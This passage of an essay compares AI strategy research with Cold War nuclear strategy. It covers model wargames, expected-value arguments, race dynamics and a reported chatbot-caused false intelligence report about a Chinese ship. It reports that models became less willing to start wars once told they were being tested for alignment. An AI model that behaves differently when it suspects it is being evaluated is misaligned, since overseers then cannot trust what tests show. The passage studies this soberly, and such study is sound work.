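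People who play wargames know that nobody will die, and AI models may also react to being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and the average was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12.

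One sentence thus changed both the answers and what drove them. A model that recognises a crisis as a game might escalate because nothing is at stake, while one that suspects a safety test might hold back. Neither response shows what the model would advise in a real crisis. Newer models have also replaced Payne's three, as Payne expected, and may play differently.

Few studies directly compare language models with people in crisis simulations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations. The models made similar choices to people in the first rounds, then diverged. An earlier study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

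The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They too knew that the crisis was imaginary, so low stakes alone cannot explain why Payne's models used nuclear weapons so readily. But many of Pauly's players were officials with reputations to protect, and their games had no scoring rule that rewarded escalation. A fairer test would have people play Payne's game under the same rules as the models.

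Until someone runs that test, AI players are most useful for the purpose Schelling had in mind, which is finding moves and mistakes that planners have overlooked. A good example is that the models did not tell their adversaries about accidents. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their officials may still take advice from AI in a crisis. Even without knowing how likely an accident is, they could check now whether their AI systems would recommend telling an adversary about one, and agree with their rivals on how to send and verify such a message.

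## Why do researchers work on such speculative questions, and are their reasons good?

Checking how an AI adviser would handle an accident takes little effort and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Spending a career on how states should behave during an intelligence explosion is harder to justify. Researchers who do so argue that the stakes are large, that few others work on the problem, and that ideas and institutions need years to mature. Some add that certain choices can't be undone, or that a single overlooked argument might be reason to reverse the best current plan.

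### Stakes and neglect

Some people in the field describe the stakes bluntly. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague, agreed and put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. These statements are good evidence of what Coxon and Hubinger believe, but Anthropic attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

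Kahn also wrote about mass death, but he was mostly interested in recovery. A table in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) runs from 2 million American dead, with the economy restored in a year, to 160 million dead and a century of rebuilding. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the gap between those two wars was far greater than the gap between peace and the smaller war, because extinction also prevents every generation that might have followed. Bostrom and many later writers on AI reason the same way.

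In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) addresses readers who share this concern for the distant future, though he thinks people who care mainly about present policy should value the work too. Besides the danger of a single machine with overwhelming power, he considers a world of many interacting AI systems and one in which AI spreads through society much as electricity did. In these worlds, harm can come from changes that no one person caused. The combustion engine, for example, brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to name one person whose better judgement would have prevented them.

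Complaints about neglect date back to the early years of nuclear strategy. In the first chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that doctors and economic officials could turn to scholars in universities, while military officers had almost no academic counterpart. He thought the theory of deterrence had suffered as a result and was still vague and inelegant fifteen years after Hiroshima. He joked that, judging by the funding of strategic research, defending Europe mattered about as much as enforcing antitrust law. Bostrom made a similar joke in 2002, writing that scholars had published more on the life of the dung fly than on threats to human existence.

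Neglect matters because early work on a problem usually achieves the most. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, going from 10 to 20 people helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one more person adds about a hundred times as much in the smaller field. This was a strong reason to work on AI strategy in 2014, but it is weaker now that RAND, CNAS and OpenAI publish on the subject. However, Rendall and colleagues still find that few international relations specialists study anything beyond narrow AI.

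### Which problems can wait?

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a discoverer's contribution is to make a discovery happen sooner, since most discoveries would have come eventually. If superintelligence is coming, proving even a great theorem only gives humanity the answer somewhat sooner than machines would have. Bostrom concludes that some talented people should postpone the eternal questions and do what he calls "philosophy with a deadline", which means working on how to survive the transition.

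One could extend this argument to strategy itself and leave the hard questions about power and peace to a superintelligence that does what people want. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some of these questions should not be left to it, because some challenges will arrive before any such system exists and some solutions have to begin early, including agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions.

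Their main illustration compresses the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and riskier.

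People would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which the century's inventions arrive when they actually did but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have their own schedules. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

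These examples make a good case for preparing procedures in advance, such as deciding who may act in an emergency. States also have a reason to sign agreements early, while the outcome of a race is uncertain. Two states with equal chances of winning may both prefer a promise to share the prize, whereas a state with a 90 percent chance will not. But the eventual winner can still break the promise, as Powell's commitment problem implies, so an early agreement is valuable only if it also creates something hard to undo, such as shared control of chip supplies.

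Waiting has advantages too, since people will know more later and may have better AI to advise them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and want governments to remove the bureaucratic obstacles that would keep officials from using such tools. Their position suggests a sensible test for whether to start a research project now, which is whether the work would come too late if it were left to a capable AI adviser. A history of arms control agreements might fail that test, but building trust between American and Chinese officials would probably pass, because trust depends on years of contact.

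### Considerations that reverse a plan

Bostrom's favourite reason for strategic research is that people may be wrong about which actions would help. He calls an idea a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn a conclusion about what to do, rather than just adjust the details. One of his examples concerns emulating a human brain on a computer. Funding this work could do harm, because partial knowledge of the brain could help engineers build a brain-inspired AI that nobody understands before anyone completes an emulation. Someone who overlooked this might fund the work because emulation seems a safer route to advanced AI than designing an alien mind.

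Nuclear strategy contained several such reversals. Schelling argued that large missile forces could be safer than very small ones, and Wohlstetter argued against basing bombers close to the enemy. Both arguments were short, and each reversed a judgment about whether a policy was good or bad without relying on evidence from an actual nuclear war.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such arguments can be valuable. Suppose a government is 60 percent sure that a policy will do 10 units of good and 40 percent sure that it will do 10 units of harm. Adopting the policy would do 2 units of good on average. If the government could first learn which outcome to expect, it would adopt the policy only in the good case, and the average would rise to 6 units. The knowledge is therefore worth 4 units, twice as much as the policy without it. A study with a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter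 is worth 0.4 units.

This assumes that the government would listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI might uncover radical new truths and that society would ignore them, much as people once resisted heliocentrism and evolution. It is also unclear when to stop looking, since the argument about brain emulation reversed an earlier one and might itself be reversed. A researcher who expects many more reversals should put little confidence in the current plan, and should prefer steps that look useful on most views or that others can undo later to steps like attacking a rival's data centres, which meets neither condition.

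### Planning for what may never happen

Kahn had to defend studying nuclear war at all. In 1961 the mathematician James Newman reviewed Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in Scientific American and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered the magazine a reply titled "Thinking About the Unthinkable". The editor turned it down, saying he would rather think about the thinkable. Kahn used the title for a book in 1962.

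Kahn's book begins with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted partly because respectable people would not discuss it. He argued that refusing to think about nuclear war would not make it less likely, and would leave presidents unprepared to make decisions in a crisis. He asked critics who disliked his cold tone whether they would prefer "a nice emotional mistake". His defence justifies having some people study terrible events, but it doesn't show that their plans are good or that a country should spend a great deal on the fallout shelters he wanted.

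Dafoe is much less attached to plans than Kahn was. He predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI drafted many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". His evidence is the effort to control the atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined such bombs in 1913 and helped Leo Szilard see what they would mean for world politics. Yet the outcome depended on matters nobody could have foreseen three decades earlier, including disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of the officials involved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, almost scuttled the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

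Dafoe thinks that trying to plan teaches people things they can use when important decisions arise. He treats research as a way to supply assets to whoever eventually makes those decisions. Written answers are one such asset, much as a usable vaccine is the goal of vaccine research. But he estimates that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from other assets, such as researchers' growing expertise, their contacts, and the authority that makes powerful people trust them.

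The figure is a personal guess. It also implies, awkwardly, that refuting a paper's argument would do little to weaken the case for funding it, because most of the value would lie outside the paper. Authority is also valuable only when the people who have it have good judgement. Kahn and Wohlstetter had a lot of authority, and officials listened to them on subjects where they were wrong as well as where they were right.

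To make the work less speculative, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022) that researchers ask what people should do if transformative AI arrived soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. In a companion piece, he imagines a company, Magma, that believes it can build such a system within a year using existing methods, and considers how Magma should train and test it. With this approach, analysts do not have to guess which countries or technologies will exist in 2060. A nearcast also covers the case with the least time to prepare, and analysts can compare it with events a year or two later.

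Karnofsky's method has held up well. He assumed that developers would train general systems on human feedback across many tasks, and leading companies went on to do much of that. The nuclear analysts worked in a similar way when they studied the bombers and missiles of the next decade. A nearcast can still mislead if AI changes governments and armies before it reaches the level in question, because the world will then no longer resemble the present. METR's measurements suggest there is less time for such changes than there seemed to be in 2022, which makes this problem smaller.

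### What is the research worth?

The expected benefit of this research depends heavily on a guess about how likely it is to work. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the transition to advanced AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that a research programme costs $100 million. Let *r* be the chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. On average, the programme saves 800 million × *r* lives.

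| Chance that research prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe (*r*) | Average number of lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | $125 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 8 | $12.5 million |

Charities that distribute mosquito nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so the programme saves lives at a lower cost only if *r* is greater than 1 in 40,000. American regulators accept a much higher cost, about $13 million for each death prevented, and would approve the programme even if *r* were 1 in 100 million. Nobody knows how to tell whether *r* is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, though saving a life would cost a thousand times more at the lower value.

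Counting future generations lowers the *r* at which the programme matches the mosquito nets, to 1 in 5 million if a trillion lives are at stake. But the case is plausible even without future people, since a chance of 1 in 10,000 would be enough for the people alive today. In this respect, Dafoe is right that the work can appeal to readers with ordinary concerns.

The table leaves out the possibility that research does harm. Research might help start a race, or persuade a frightened government to attack. In this example catastrophe has only a 10 percent chance, so a future without one is nine times as likely as a future with one. If *r* is 1 in 40,000, a 1 in 360,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened cancels the whole benefit. If catastrophe were as likely as not, the chance of causing one would have to equal *r* to cancel the benefit. The less likely people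 think catastrophe is, the more they should therefore worry about making things worse, and the less reason they have to take a chance on bold proposals.

There is some historical evidence about *r*. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a major catastrophe. Sandia engineers led by Robert Peurifoy spent years persuading the armed forces to fit devices that would keep a bomb inert in a fire or crash. This small group's research almost certainly reduced the danger, though nobody can say by how much, because no American nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. It is much harder to show that a theory of deterrence prevented a nuclear war.

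### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

If a large enough number of future lives can make up for any small *r*, the calculation seems to justify absurd choices too. Bostrom himself described this problem in his 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. Whenever Pascal replies that the promise is almost certainly false, the mugger raises the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A funder who followed the same rule would have to give money to whoever promised the largest benefit, even if the promise was almost certainly false.

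Researchers usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. A 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe is higher than many risks that people insure against. This answers only half of the objection, because the worked case multiplies that chance by the chance that the research matters, and the product may still be very small. A better reply is to consider the field as a whole. If a thousand researchers each improve the odds by 1 in a million, together they improve them by 1 in 1,000, and a government could reasonably fund that. People vote for similar reasons, although one vote almost never decides an election.

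Ignoring probabilities below some limit creates its own problem, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone is certain to save a million people and then receives a series of offers, each of which cuts the chance of success by 1 percent of its current level and multiplies the number saved by ten. Every offer looks attractive by itself, but after a thousand of them, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000. Accepting them all is reckless, yet stopping at any point means refusing to save ten times as many people because of a slightly lower chance. The only alternative is to deny that a chain of improvements leads to something better.

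No rule seems right in every case, which is a good reason to avoid relying on cases where the rules disagree. Researchers can justify a project without settling the paradox if it would be worthwhile for people now alive and someone can defend its *r* by pointing to a decision the project might influence. They do need to settle it if the case for the project depends on trillions of future people and a path to influence that nobody can describe.

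### Careers, patrons and access

Most of the people who judge whether this work is worthwhile make their living from it. That was also true of the nuclear strategists, but the two groups have had different funders and access to different secrets.

| | Nuclear strategists | AI strategists |
|---|---|---|
| Common backgrounds | Economics, mathematics, physics, political science | Philosophy, machine learning, forecasting, and lately political science |
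| Main patrons | The US Air Force, with some foundation money | Philanthropists who made fortunes in technology, and AI companies |
| Who holds the secret evidence | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Usual route to influence | Classified briefings, then posts in the Pentagon | Think tanks, company policy teams, and public essays |
| Likely bias | Overestimating the enemy | Taking the importance of AGI for granted |

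Several researchers in the newer field have moved into AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on socially useful careers, Dafoe went from academic work on great power conflict to founding the Centre for the Governance of AI, and then to directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Brundage went from Oxford to OpenAI before becoming an independent critic, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. On Dafoe's account of research, such moves are a success because they put experts close to the people who make decisions, but they also give those experts an employer with a stake in the AI race. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund after publishing *Situational Awareness*, so he stands to gain if investors come to share his forecasts.

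Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside companies. RAND's published list of donors includes Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an early investment in Anthropic. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

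RAND says that donors don't influence its findings. That may be true, but the main effect of their money may be on who gets funded. Donors can choose whom to support, and someone who doubts that AGI matters is unlikely to apply for a grant to study its geopolitics. The Air Force had a similar influence. It tolerated Wohlstetter's embarrassing study of bomber bases, but it had little reason to pay for research on whether the country needed so many bombers. The remedy in both cases is to fund some capable sceptics. RAND did publish Fearon's attack on claims that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, which suggests that donors' money can also support dissenting work.

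The two fields differ more in access than in funding. Nuclear analysts with security clearances could see classified estimates, even if many were wrong. Outside researchers on AI depend on what companies choose to reveal, and researchers inside may be unable to publish what they know. Dafoe wants experts with "trusted access" to people with power. For advanced AI, that increasingly means access to a few companies, and no public authority decides who gets it.

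### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that researchers who describe a race may help to cause it. They warned that the language of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes caution look like weakness and makes rivals harder to talk to. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, so American policymakers might be responding to a race they were inventing.

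The two-state game explains how this could happen. When the loss from a catastrophe is three times the value of the prize, each state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 71 percent likely to pause. An analyst who lowers a government's estimate from 75 to 65 percent therefore leads it to race instead of pausing, even if the rival's plans have not changed. The rival then sees the government racing and has good reason to race too, which makes the analyst's warning look correct.

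Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The letter was one of several things that led to the Manhattan Project, which kept growing after Germany had given up on a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany wasn't building one, but almost nobody else did. Dafoe cites Szilard as someone who saw the need for global control partly because of early speculation, but the same foresight also helped start the arms race Szilard wanted to prevent.

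Kahn's answer to Newman also applies here. Talk of a race would continue even if researchers stayed silent, because politicians and companies have their own reasons to keep it going. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rivals. Dafoe has also argued that technology only creates options, while military and economic competition pushes people to take them. If he is right, telling citizens that they can simply choose not to race would give them a naive picture of what is possible.

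That reply defends only accurate descriptions of competition. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise Washington to avoid provoking it. Writers can reduce the danger by separating what Chinese leaders are doing from what they might do, and by saying what evidence would show a change of course. Szilard had no such evidence in 1939 and arguably could not wait for it, but analysts in 2026 have far more information about Chinese companies than he had about German physicists.

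### Whose security?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Ten years later, Aschenbrenner called his outlook "AGI realism" and listed among its principles that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Critics fear that this framing will displace international security, the question of what would make all countries safer.

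In the 1990s, the international relations scholars Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan described this process as "securitisation", in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and thereby justify exceptional measures. Framing an issue this way changes which responses seem reasonable. A government that treats AI safety as a shared problem might publish its safety methods, while one that treats those methods as a national asset will classify them. People can also adopt the framing without noticing. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, worry about concentrated power and suggest spreading data centres and chip supplies across democratic countries, but to a reader in Beijing that would look like a proposal to concentrate power among China's rivals.

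Researchers can fairly defend framing their advice around one country's interests, because national officials make these decisions and listen to such arguments. Much of Schelling's work was written this way for Americans, yet his advice to buy a distrustful partner a padlock helps both sides. Such advice is dangerous mainly when it would stop working if the rival adopted it too. Both superpowers could make themselves safer by protecting their missiles in submarines, but they could not both hold a decisive lead, so a plan that depends on such a lead offers the other side only defeat. Many American policy papers on AI never discuss what would happen if China followed the same advice.

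### The false report about a Chinese ship

While researchers study superintelligence, armed forces are already using AI that makes mistakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, and wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the details of CNN's account.

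An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write up the error as a standard report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence. American aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the evidence and stopped the operation.

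One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). That may be an exaggeration. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The affair caused lasting anger in China but no fighting. It also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of error without AI. In 2026, AI quickly turned one analyst's mistake into a document that other people trusted. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying information that AI produces.

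Biddle uses the incident to accuse the technology world of imagining doomsdays while ignoring a real one between nuclear powers. The complaint has some force as a criticism of public attention, but it is only partly fair to the research. In 2020 Dafoe listed "relatively mundane" changes in sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons among the ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. In 1960 Schelling had already analysed how false alarms spread fear. But the analyst's superiors would not have learned to check the manifest from a paper on deterring superintelligence or a model of an AI race.

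Some evidence suggests that worries about extinction don't push out other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risks from AI did not make participants less worried about immediate harms. But budgets and experts' time are more limited than worry, so a defence ministry that hires ten people to study AGI can't also assign them to audit its chatbots.

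The two kinds of work overlap most in intelligence analysis. Officials caught the false report because someone could compare it with the evidence on one ship. A report that a rival was weeks away from superintelligence would be far harder to check, and a government that believed the report might think there was no time to check it. Procedures for tracing every claim in an AI-written report back to its source would help in both cases, and armed forces need them whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.
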